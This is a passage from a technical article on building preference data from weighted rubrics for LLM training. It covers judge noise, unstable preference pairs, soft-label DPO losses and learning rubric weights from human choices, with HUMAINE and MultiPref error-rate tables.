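These percentages are not a general estimate of judge noise, because Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, used two older models and gave them no list of criteria. Stronger judges that give separate pass/fail verdicts can be much more consistent; *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reported a disagreement rate of 1.27%. Developers therefore need to measure the noise in their own judge.

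A sample of 200 pairs would be a reasonable start. Judging both responses in each pair on ten criteria takes 4,000 calls. Five repeats with the original prompt and five with paraphrases would take 40,000, half as many as scoring the whole dataset in the earlier example. The paraphrases could follow the method of Pan, Yang and colleagues. They checked by hand that each version kept the original meaning and set the temperature to zero, so disagreement between versions came mainly from the wording.

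The developer totals each pass under the rubric's own weights and counts how often the winner changes. This rate is directly comparable to the reversal rate from new weights. For the medication answers, suppose each of the ten verdicts has an independent 5% chance of flipping. B then wins 9% of the time, and another 7% of comparisons end in a tie. B also wins 9% of the time when every weight can be wrong by up to half, so for this pair, a 5% error rate in the verdicts affects the result at least as much as that uncertainty in the weights.

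If noise causes most of the reversals, improving the judge will help more than refining the weights. But reversals from a wrong weight do more harm than random ones at the same rate, because random ones partly cancel out over many pairs. Rerunning the judge also can't reveal mistakes it makes every time, so people should check some verdicts, starting with those on the most heavily weighted criteria.

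### Training two small policies

The first six steps count reversed preferences but can't predict what a policy will learn from them, because that depends on whether the policy can satisfy all the criteria at once.

The most informative test uses the two admissible weightings that rank the most pairs differently. The developer trains a small policy under each, then repeats both runs with a different random seed to see how much results vary by chance. The developer then scores all four policies under both weightings and on each criterion separately, preferably with a different judge from the one used in training.

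If the policies differ no more between weightings than between seeds, the choice of weights probably doesn't matter much at this scale. If each policy scores best under the weighting it was trained on, and one gives more correct doses while the other writes shorter answers, the writers have to decide which they want, and they can now do so by reading the answers instead of comparing numbers.

For DPO, relabelling the stored pairs requires no new verdicts. Reinforcement learning is much more expensive because a run of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and ten criteria, takes about a million verdicts. A small policy may also respond differently from a large one, so developers on a small budget should fund the sixth step first.

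### What to do with unstable pairs

After the audit, some preferences will still depend on which admissible weights are chosen. Pan and colleagues measured how often such preferences match people's own choices in HUMAINE, where each person also picked an overall winner. They counted an error when the rule and the person picked different winners, and excluded comparisons that the person called a tie.

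Dominance settled 78.0% of the comparisons, with an error rate of 0.87%. Limiting the weights to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5%, with an error rate of 3.9%. The published counts can be broken down further.

| Criterion scores | Comparisons | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner ahead on two or more criteria, behind on none | 18,650 | 59 | 0.3% |
| Winner ahead on one criterion, behind on none | 3,787 | 137 | 3.6% |
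| Three criteria against one | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Two criteria against one | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

The weight limits don't settle the preferences in the last group, so its error rate comes from simply counting criteria. Errors were more than three times as common there as in the three-to-one group, which supports treating preferences differently depending on how stable they are.

The second row shows that a stable preference can still be wrong. No positive weights can reverse these preferences, yet they were wrong about as often as the three-to-one conflicts. When the lead is on only one criterion, a small scoring mistake or a consideration outside the four criteria can change the overall choice. The same person also scored the criteria and chose the overall winner, so error rates would probably be higher with an AI judge's scores.

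Dropping unstable pairs is the easiest option, and it makes sense when data are plentiful. Developers often drop pairs with small margins instead, but this removes different pairs. In HUMAINE, requiring a lead of at least two criteria would discard 4,619 dominated pairs (including ties) that no weights could reverse, and would keep the three-to-one conflicts. A margin filter removes many errors, so a developer might use both filters, but should report them separately.

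Marking an unstable pair as a tie is not the same as dropping it. One way to include ties in DPO is a loss with a soft label:

loss = −s log σ(β(u − v)) − (1 − s) log σ(−β(u − v))

As before, u and v are the rises in the two responses' log-probabilities since training began. The label s runs from 0.5 for a tie to 1 for a firm preference. At s = 0.5, the loss is lowest when u and v are equal, so training on the pair counteracts any preference between the two responses that the policy has learned from other examples. This is appropriate when the answers are equally good, but harmful for the medication answers, because one of them has the wrong dose.

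The same formula can reduce a pair's influence without treating it as a tie. If 67% of admissible weightings favour A, as with the ranges above, setting s to 0.67 makes the initial push towards A about a third as strong as with a firm label. The push also stops once β(u − v) reaches about 0.7, whereas with a firm label it continues. In GRPO, averaging the advantages over many admissible weightings has a similar effect, lowering A's advantage from 1 to about 0.35 in a group containing only the two medication answers. The drawback is that the 67% depends on how the analyst draws the weights.

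Sending the most doubtful pairs to people can be efficient. In HUMAINE, the bounded weights failed to settle 8.3% of the pairs that equal weights settled, and those pairs contained 54% of the errors. Equal weights had still judged most of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also found that models trained to predict errors caught about as many with the same amount of review, but the bounded-weight rule is simpler and needs no training data.

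The writers' remaining option is to declare a trade-off that settles the pair. They should record it as a new assumption and measure errors among the newly settled pairs separately. In HUMAINE, the bounded-weights rule had an error rate of 3.9% on the newly settled pairs but only 0.97% overall, because most of the pairs it settled were dominated pairs.

Trade-off limits can also be one-sided, for example by allowing safety a larger weight than the other criteria. In the three-to-one conflicts that these safety limits leave undecided, verdicts under the 0.20–0.40 limits were wrong in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) in the other three-to-one conflicts. The error counts are small, but they suggest that the safety limits leave undecided the cases where a verdict is more likely to be wrong.

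Pan and colleagues also set a 2.5% limit on the error rate and used statistical upper bounds to decide which rules met it. Equal weights narrowly failed under one correction for testing several rules at once and passed under another. Using the second correction would have raised the share of settled comparisons to 87.8%. Such a limit is useful, but the developer has to defend both its value and the way it is tested.

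### Learning weights from people's choices

Rubric writers who find it hard to state trade-offs can instead pick the response they prefer in each of several pairs. Robust ordinal regression then keeps only the weights that agree with every choice. Pan and colleagues tested how well such weights predict later choices, using the earliest conflicting pairs that each of the 80 MultiPref raters judged.

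| Maximum choices used per person | Additional preferences settled | Errors among those with a clear human choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| 8 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

In the main test, with up to four choices per person, the method settled an additional 2.3% of 4,847 comparisons. Its error rate on those was 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. Asking for up to eight choices settled fewer pairs, partly because more people made choices that fitted no set of weights, and for them the method used dominance alone.

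A likely reason for the high error rate is that the method treats each choice as certain, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the correct weights. People may also have chosen a response for a reason that none of the three criteria covers, which the method would wrongly count as evidence about the weights.

Rubric writers could avoid part of this problem by comparing simple descriptions rather than real responses, for example an answer whose only strength is the correct dose and one whose only strength is being short. They could also make each comparison twice and discard inconsistent choices. They should then test the resulting weights on new pairs, since weights that fit all the earlier choices can still be wrong.

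### Does filtering remove what the model needs to learn?

One objection to dropping unstable pairs is that a model can learn trade-offs only from pairs whose criteria conflict, which is true for an additive score. A dominated pair is compatible with every set of positive weights, so it contains no information about which criterion matters more. A policy trained only on dominated pairs would learn that a correct dose is good and that brevity is good, but not which to choose when it can't have both.

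The objection rules out dropping all conflicts, but some conflicts have the same winner under every weighting in the allowed ranges. With the ranges used above, the dose has at least 30% of the weight and the length limit at most 25%. A correct dose in a long answer therefore always beats a wrong dose in a short one, if the answers are otherwise equal. Pairs like this stay in the data and teach the policy a trade-off that the writers have agreed on. The dropped pairs involve trade-offs that the writers have not settled, and training on them would teach the policy preferences that depend on which weights were chosen.

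Filtering can still distort what the policy learns. The remaining conflicts are lopsided, with the more important side clearly winning. A policy trained only on these would never encounter a case in which several lesser strengths together come close to outweighing the dose. It could therefore learn that the dose outweighs any number of other criteria, even if the writers wanted a balance.

The dropped pairs may also come mainly from certain kinds of task. In Yagubyan's experiment, verdicts were least stable on coding, writing and reasoning, while both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge questions and role-play. A filter based on repeated verdicts would therefore remove more of the open-ended work that developers use rubrics for. Before dropping any pairs, a developer should count the affected ones by type of task and by the criteria in conflict.

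If almost all of one kind of conflict would disappear, it is better to keep a sample and have people label it, or to ask the writers for a trade-off. In the medication example, the two trade-offs that make the preference for A necessary would be enough to keep every similar pair in the training data.
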